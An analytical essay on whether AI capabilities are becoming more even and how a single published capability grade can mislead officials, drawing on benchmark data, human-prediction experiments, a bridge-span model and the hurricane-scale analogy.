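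Part of the narrowing occurs because scores can't exceed 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that limit on four of the tests, so its strongest abilities had no room to improve while the weak ones caught up. Comparing error rates instead of scores can even reverse the result. Between the oldest model and the newest, wrong answers fell from 8 to 1 out of 184 on vocabulary, and from 23 to 10 out of 49 on spotting missing details in pictures. The difference between the two scores shrank from 43 percentage points to 20, but the ratio of the picture error rate to the vocabulary error rate rose from 11 to 38. One more vocabulary mistake by the newest model would have halved that last figure, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap would still have widened by this measure.

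The nine tests also have no human scores, so they measure how widely a model's results vary but not how far its pattern of results differs from the human one.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, the same 615 open-ended business questions. The average score, which includes partial credit, rose from 63.9% to 87.2%. The share of complete answers rose from 13.2% to 47.6%, so the gap between the two measures fell from about 51 percentage points to about 40. This is some evidence against a widening gap, although questions with a marking scheme are easier to check than most open-ended work.

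### Whether the floor or the peaks rise faster

Contrary to what the Gemini results suggest, Coey thinks the gap between AI's best and worst performance is growing, because the best performance keeps improving while every model so far still makes basic mistakes on some tasks. Progress therefore looks fast to people who judge AI by its best work and slow to those who judge it by its worst.

The two conclusions are compatible because each depends on how researchers choose the tasks. On a fixed set of tests, the highest scores eventually reach 100%, so the gap has to shrink if the lowest scores keep rising. If researchers can add any task, they will keep finding new failures, and the lowest scores will stay low however much the models improve, while the highest can keep rising.

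Even with an agreed list of tasks, comparing the two rates of progress requires a common unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such unit. Nobody can say whether going from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis is a bigger step than going from a dull course website to a good one. Changes in the general factor don't help much either, since they describe how models differ from one another.

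AI systems' abilities seem to be getting more even where developers can test them easily. The gap between those abilities and performance on open-ended work is probably not closing as fast. It may be widening, but there is still little evidence that it is. A single level may therefore become a better summary of benchmark results without becoming a much better guide to how well a system will do work that is hard to grade.

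Judging AI by its worst performance gives a late warning, even though it looks cautious. Coey points out that if a very uneven system's worst ability matches a person's, its average and best abilities will already be far beyond human level.

An AI system can also have large effects while it is still uneven, because people can do the tasks it is bad at. In Coey's simple model, the output of a job is the product of the scores on its tasks. Suppose a job has three tasks, on which an AI scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 and a person scores 0.6 on each. The AI alone produces 0.16 and the person alone 0.22. If the AI does the first two tasks and the person does the third, they produce 0.49. This works only if the job is easy to split, and many messy jobs are not. But Coey expects employers to redesign jobs to make them easier to split, since they would have a strong financial reason to.

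## How officials read a single grade, and in which direction they err

Officials mainly decide how to protect people from what an AI system can do, and which work it can do well enough to be given. The same grade can mislead them in opposite ways on these two decisions.

Suppose an evaluator rates an invented system from 1 to 5 on six abilities and publishes only the average, "level 3 out of 5":

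| Ability | Rating |
|---|---|
| Programming | 5 |
| Cyber attack | 5 |
| Mathematics | 4 |
| Checking its own work | 2 |
| Following a long rulebook | 1 |
| Reading scanned forms | 1 |

A security official plans to strengthen hospital networks once AI reaches level 4 in cyber attack. The single overall grade is still below 4, so the official puts the work in next year's budget. But criminals can already use AI with level 5 ability in cyber attack, so the protection comes late.

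Suppose a benefits agency decides 10,000 claims a month and thinks a level 3 AI system is good enough to do the work. A system at level 3 in reading forms and following rules gets 2% of claims wrong, and one at level 1 gets 20% wrong. If the agency uses a system graded level 3 overall that is only at level 1 in these skills, it hands over the work too early and gets 2,000 wrong decisions a month instead of the 200 it expected.

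The security official underestimated the system and the agency overestimated it, but both underestimated the risk. With a different profile behind the same grade, both could have been too cautious:

| | The ability that matters is above the grade | The ability that matters is below the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Security official, who fears the ability | Protection comes late | Safeguards are unnecessary |
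| Benefits agency, which relies on the ability | People keep doing work they could hand over | The agency hands over work too early |

A grade alone doesn't show which way a reader will err, but it does limit how large the error can be in each direction. On a scale from 1 to 5, a system that averages 2 can have an ability three levels above its grade, but none more than one level below. For a system that averages 4, the limits are one level above and three below. Low and middle grades are therefore more dangerous for the security official, and high grades for the agency.

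### What we know about officials

These examples assume that officials read a grade as a description of each separate ability. No published experiment seems to have tested this by describing the same system to legislators, civil servants or regulators as either a single level or a profile and comparing their decisions. There also seems to be no well-documented government decision based mainly on an overall capability grade.

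There are many warnings that test results can mislead policymakers. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* argues that developers test models on narrow tasks but make sweeping claims about their abilities, which leaves policymakers with potentially misleading assessments. For example, someone might wrongly conclude from a model's success on olympiad problems that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) calls the benchmark score "a governance instrument" because it appears in regulatory filings and companies' press releases. This suggests that officials see such scores, but it isn't evidence of how they interpret them.

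The closest thing to a documented decision concerns productivity. Markson (2026), in *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*, reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that a single productivity estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions and change workforce plans for thousands of civil servants. Such an estimate measures hours saved rather than capability, but like a capability level, it sums up very different tasks in one figure.

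Officials may read grades better than most people, since they have advisers and can ask for the full report, or worse, since many of them judge systems they have never used. We have no direct evidence, so we have to rely on studies of other people.

### Consultants who couldn't see the frontier

The consultant experiment that introduced the word "jagged" is the best-known evidence that professionals can't easily tell what an AI system will do badly. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues divided the 758 consultants into three groups. One worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 and some training in using it.

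About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited the model, such as thinking up a new shoe and planning how to sell it. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher.

The other half had to advise a company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The researchers designed the problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, because the notes changed what the figures meant. About 84% of the consultants without AI found the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the training.

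This is the benefits agency's error. Many of the consultants trusted the model where they shouldn't have, even though they could do the task themselves and had the model in front of them. An official who has only a grade knows less than they did.

But the experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers chose the problem for its difficulty. Newer models would probably solve it. *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), but the results are for GPT-4 as it was in 2023. The consultants also used the system themselves rather than reading a summary of it.

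### From one success to the next

A reader who uses a grade has to generalise from the tested tasks to the task at hand. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from a single answer. Participants estimated how likely an AI was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects from mathematics to law.

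For most random pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. For example, a right answer about a television comedy did not affect what they expected in arithmetic. People were more likely to revise their expectations after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% in a statistical model of their judgements.

These habits can fail with AI, though they would be sensible for judging a person. When the model Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out an economic quantity, people became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

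Vafa and colleagues show that a better model can give worse results in use. Suppose one model can answer every arithmetic question and nothing else, while a second can also answer questions on multivariable calculus but not on simpler, single-variable calculus. The second model would score higher on any fair test. But a user who sees it do advanced calculus may trust it with all mathematics. If the user gives it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong. The same user gives the first model only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes.

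It is less clear how often this happens with real models. The researchers scored eight models, all now old, on how well their results matched people's expectations. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) if people would use a model whenever they thought it more likely to be right than wrong. It scored lowest if they would use it only when 99% sure it was right, with 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes matter a lot. But these two scores are very close, and the comparison used 500 sampled pairs of questions and relied on predictions of people's beliefs, not their actual decisions. I put more weight on the simpler finding that people generalise in consistent ways that don't fit how the models succeed and fail.

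The study may understate the problem with grades. Its participants rarely drew conclusions about one field from an unrelated one, which protected them from some errors. Someone reading an overall grade lacks that protection, because they don't know which fields the successes came from.

### What is hard for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024, revised 2025) offer an explanation in *Human Learning about AI*. They think people assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI, so an AI seems very able when it does something difficult and hopeless when it fails at something easy.

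One study compared ChatGPT 3.5 with people on 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT solved 82% of them and the average person solved 67%, but ChatGPT did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. The 911 participants who predicted its results still expected it to do worse on the hard ones. As the problems got harder for people, these predictions fell about half as steeply as other participants' predictions about people, so participants allowed for some difference between humans and AI, but not enough.

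In another experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, the participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. The expected results were:

| Choice | Correct answers out of 20 |
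|---|---|
| People do the easy problems, AI does the hard ones | 14.4 |
| AI does everything | 13.2 |
| People do everything | 10.1 |

Some participants saw an AI with a name and a typing effect, and 34% of them gave it everything. Only 15% did so when the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box". In the first group, 55% made the best choice, compared with 73% in the second. The groups had just 59 and 58 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it is striking that so many still missed the best choice after 60 rounds of feedback.

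The mistake also did fairly little harm, leading to 1.2 fewer correct answers out of 20, while refusing to use the AI at all would have led to 4.3 fewer. For an official, the same mistake could easily be the worse of the two, because wrongly refusing a benefit may do far more harm than delaying one.

People also reject good systems because of silly mistakes. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents some wrong answers from Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot that was highly accurate overall. The answers were all equally useless, but some misunderstood the question in more reasonable ways than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is a more reasonable error than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw reasonable errors, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw unreasonable ones.

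This could also lead to the security official's error. An official who has watched a chatbot fail at a child's puzzle may not believe that the same model can break into a company's computer systems. People share the most absurd-looking failures most widely, which probably makes this worse.

### Newer studies and the effect of experience

The studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than they predicted an AI's. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports three studies with 24 simple tasks. In one, some people predicted how much time and effort they would spend with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks. The first group overestimated how much the chatbot would help. Much office work is simple, so these tasks are closer to the agency's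 situation than a difficult consulting case is.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) calls the underlying mistake a "fallacy of composition", in which people infer broad competence, including at untested tasks, from strong performance on a narrow task. Someone might rely on a companion chatbot in a mental health crisis because it is good at conversation. People may be more likely to make this mistake if they think a model has the general mental capacities that would explain the same success in a person. If so, a grade for "general intelligence" could encourage the mistake more than a grade for "performance on these forty tests", though nobody seems to have compared the two.

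*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which models how workers overestimate and underestimate AI, argues that practice won't fully correct these errors because it is hard to learn a system's true ability from feedback. It also cites a 2015 experiment in which people became especially averse to an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. Officials get less feedback than most users, and a security official may get none until an attack happens.

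### When an average understates the losses

Even someone who makes none of these mistakes can be misled by an average. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* compares an AI system's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge. The system is reliable close to a pylon and unreliable in the middle of a long span. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate an average of no more than 6 metres would wrongly accept the bridge based on the published average of 5.

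In the full model, the pylons stand at random points along a line, with an average of λ pylons per unit of length. The average gap is 1/λ. A random task is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, and the gap around it averages 2/λ. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error is X/6. The user's expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what the average gap would suggest. If q is the largest average error the user can accept, it makes sense to adopt the system for everything only if:

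q ≥ 1 / (3λ)

Doubling the number of pylons halves the error, but users still experience gaps twice as long as the average. On these assumptions, a better model is just as uneven in relative terms. That could be why people still run into surprising failures even as benchmark scores improve.

The doubling depends on the pylons being randomly placed and on the evaluator counting all gaps equally. A benchmark that sampled tasks as often as users meet them would give the right average. The revised version of *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) states more generally that an organisation's losses exceed those on the benchmark when it uses the system most for the tasks the system handles worst.

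Here is an invented example with two offices that use the same system. The benchmark gives each kind of task equal weight.

| Task | Error rate | Share of Office A's work | Share of Office B's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard letters | 2% | 60% | 10% |
| Simple claims | 4% | 20% | 10% |
| Appeals | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Handwritten forms | 24% | 10% | 60% |
| **Overall error rate** | **10% on the benchmark** | **5.4%** | **17%** |

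The benchmark understates how well the AI would perform for Office A and overstates it for Office B. Neither office could know this without the separate error rates and a count of its own tasks.

For the security official, the average understates how well a system will perform, because attackers will mostly use it for what it does best.

The earlier version can also be used to estimate what the missing information is worth. If a system's average error is exactly the largest a user can accept, the user gains nothing by using it for everything. If the user could see how reliable it was on each task, and used it only where it was good enough, they would get about 34% of the benefit of a perfect system. If the average error is a third of the acceptable level, the user gets 67% of the full benefit without this information and 68% with it. A profile is therefore worth a lot for a system that is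 only just good enough and very little for one that is good enough for everything. The same system can be only just good enough for deciding appeals and more than good enough for drafting letters, since errors in a draft matter less.

These results come from a simple mathematical model, not measurements. The model assumes a perfectly rational user, so any losses from misreading the grade would be additional.

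### When the grade stands still

Officials also compare today's grade with last year's. Leicht (2024) argues in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* that a pause in AI progress would make policymakers complacent. They would lose interest in regulation and stop trusting people whose warnings had not come true, while companies would press them to remove restrictions. Meanwhile, computing power would get cheaper and more people would come to depend on AI, so when progress resumed, its effects could arrive very quickly.

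The argument is plausible, but Leicht gives no data on how policymakers behave, and the pause that seemed possible in 2024 hasn't happened. A coarse grade can still make it look as if one has. Suppose a system's six ratings add up to 16, so the average is 2.7 and the published level is 3. If its cyber attack rating alone then rises from 2 to 5, the average becomes 3.2 and the published level stays at 3. Something like this happened with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which got the same score on one general index although only Astra could get through the hardest test network.

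An official who saw no change for a year could reasonably cut the budget for testing. Leicht recommends giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to follow the field themselves, which would help at any pace of progress. Leicht also advises against overstating what the next models will do, because policymakers will remember failed predictions. A warning about one named ability is easier to get right and to check afterwards than a warning about AI in general.

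### A public grade for hurricanes

For about fifty years, weather services have used a single public grade for a complex danger. The Saffir–Simpson scale rates hurricanes from 1 to 5. According to *The growing inadequacy of an open-ended Saffir–Simpson hurricane wind scale* (Wehner and Kossin, 2024), the US National Hurricane Center introduced the scale in the early 1970s and based it on wind, storm surge (seawater the storm pushes ashore) and air pressure. Today the category depends only on wind.

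The Weather Network's *Study urges forecasters to adopt new hurricane intensity scale* attributes the vast majority of hurricane deaths to storm surge or flooding rain. Hurricane Helene had weakened greatly by the time it caused historic floods in western North Carolina. In 2017, Harvey ranked as a tropical storm, below category 1, while it flooded the Houston area, where more than 1.5 metres of rain fell in places.

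The category was accurate in both cases, because the winds had dropped. Anyone who read it as a measure of overall danger made the security official's error. Confusion is still likely after decades of public use, which is a reason to doubt that familiarity alone will teach officials to read AI grades correctly.

The comparison is inexact because the hurricane category leaves out flooding altogether, while an average AI score may include the dangerous ability but dilute it. Forecasters also know which three hazards matter and can estimate each one, but AI evaluators may not have thought of the ability that turns out to be dangerous. The comparison also doesn't cover the risk of relying on a system to do a job, so it doesn't apply to the benefits agency.

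Hurricane research has a large experiment on how to present the grade, which AI research lacks. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* compared the wind scale with the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which also covers storm surge and rain. About 4,000 residents of US coastal states saw warnings that used one scale or the other. Those who saw the new scale were substantially better at identifying the main hazard, and more willing to evacuate when surge or rain put the storm at least two categories higher than its wind did. People who identified the hazard correctly were more likely to plan the right precautions, such as sandbags against flooding. The results were inconclusive on whether the new scale directly affected precautions against water.

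The experiment measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what they would do in a storm. They may also have been more willing to evacuate simply because they saw a higher number. That can't explain why they identified the hazard better, which is the more useful finding for AI. It suggests that ordinary readers can handle a grade that accounts for more than one danger.

### Better ways to present a grade

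People often suggest publishing a range, such as "level 3, plus or minus 0.2". This is good practice, but the range usually describes how precisely the evaluator has measured the average. The invented system with ratings of 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 1 averages exactly 3, even though its abilities vary widely. A narrow range could make things worse if readers took it to mean that all the abilities were close to 3.

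Putting the lowest and highest scores beside the level is more useful. The security official and the benefits agency would both see from "Level 3, lowest 1, highest 5" that they need to know more, but not what to ask about, so the names of the abilities matter more than the numbers. "Level 3, highest in cyber attack, lowest in reading scanned forms" still fits on one line and would have prevented both errors.

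Showing a model's weaknesses as prominently as its strengths also seems important. Morris and colleagues warn that people may overestimate how well a model does at its worst because they have seen its most impressive results. A list of strengths alone could therefore help the security official but mislead the agency. They suggest putting a jaggedness profile in the system card, the document developers publish about a model. A model could also warn users when a request falls in one of its weak areas and recommend a different model. Both ideas need testing, especially the second, since a model that is bad at judging its own work may fail to give the warning when it is needed.

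Gans recommends that developers report performance for each category of task and that organisations weight the results by their own mix of tasks, as in the example of the two offices. For an agency that wants to hand work over to AI, this is better than any overall grade. The agency would first have to find out what its work consists of, which may take more effort than reading the scores.

A report written for one decision may serve a security official better. Wei (2025), in *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, advises evaluators to test capabilities that would lead policymakers to act, and to present the results with a concrete account of the risk and some policy options. "This model can break into an undefended company network without expert help, and these are the systems to protect first" leaves much less to interpret than "level 3". But somebody has to foresee the decision. A report for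 the security official would not help the benefits agency much, so a government would need many reports.

Officials also need to know what the evaluator didn't test. A guide for policymakers from EvalEval recommends checking four things: whether others could reproduce a score, whether the tests covered the relevant risks, who ran them, and whether the models are comparable. Only about 3% of the scores in its collection have complete documentation of how the test was set up. The guide also warns that "Absence of a result is not evidence of safety". An average makes a missing result especially easy to overlook, because the untested ability is left out of the calculation.

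There is some evidence that warnings about specific weaknesses help. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants labelled 30 items with help from an AI, and some also got descriptions of where it tended to fail. The descriptions improved results for product reviews and photographs of birds, but not for satellite images. Participants with the descriptions also got better during the session, by about 0.6 percentage points per item for reviews and 0.3 for birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points in total. The systems were old and narrow. Participants also used the descriptions straight away on simple labelling tasks, whereas an official would have to remember the warning months later and apply it to a policy.

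General advice such as "AI is jagged, so be careful" may not work as well, because it doesn't specify where to be careful. In the consultant experiment, consultants trained to use GPT-4 did worse on the difficult problem than those without the training, perhaps because the training made them more confident.

The wording of a grade could also affect how officials read it. In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, plainer, less human descriptions seemed to make people less likely to assume that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. If that effect is real, "Competent" and "Expert" may be poor names for levels, because people may expect of the AI what they would expect of a human expert. "Level 3" has fewer such associations but also conveys less information.

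Researchers could test most of these ideas by adapting the hurricane experiment. Each official would see the same AI system described as a level, a profile, or a level with its highest and lowest abilities named, and would then decide whether to fund new defences and whether to hand over a benefits service to the system. The study would need both decisions, because a format that makes officials more cautious about everything would appear to succeed on the first if the danger was real, even though it could be a bad way to present the evidence.
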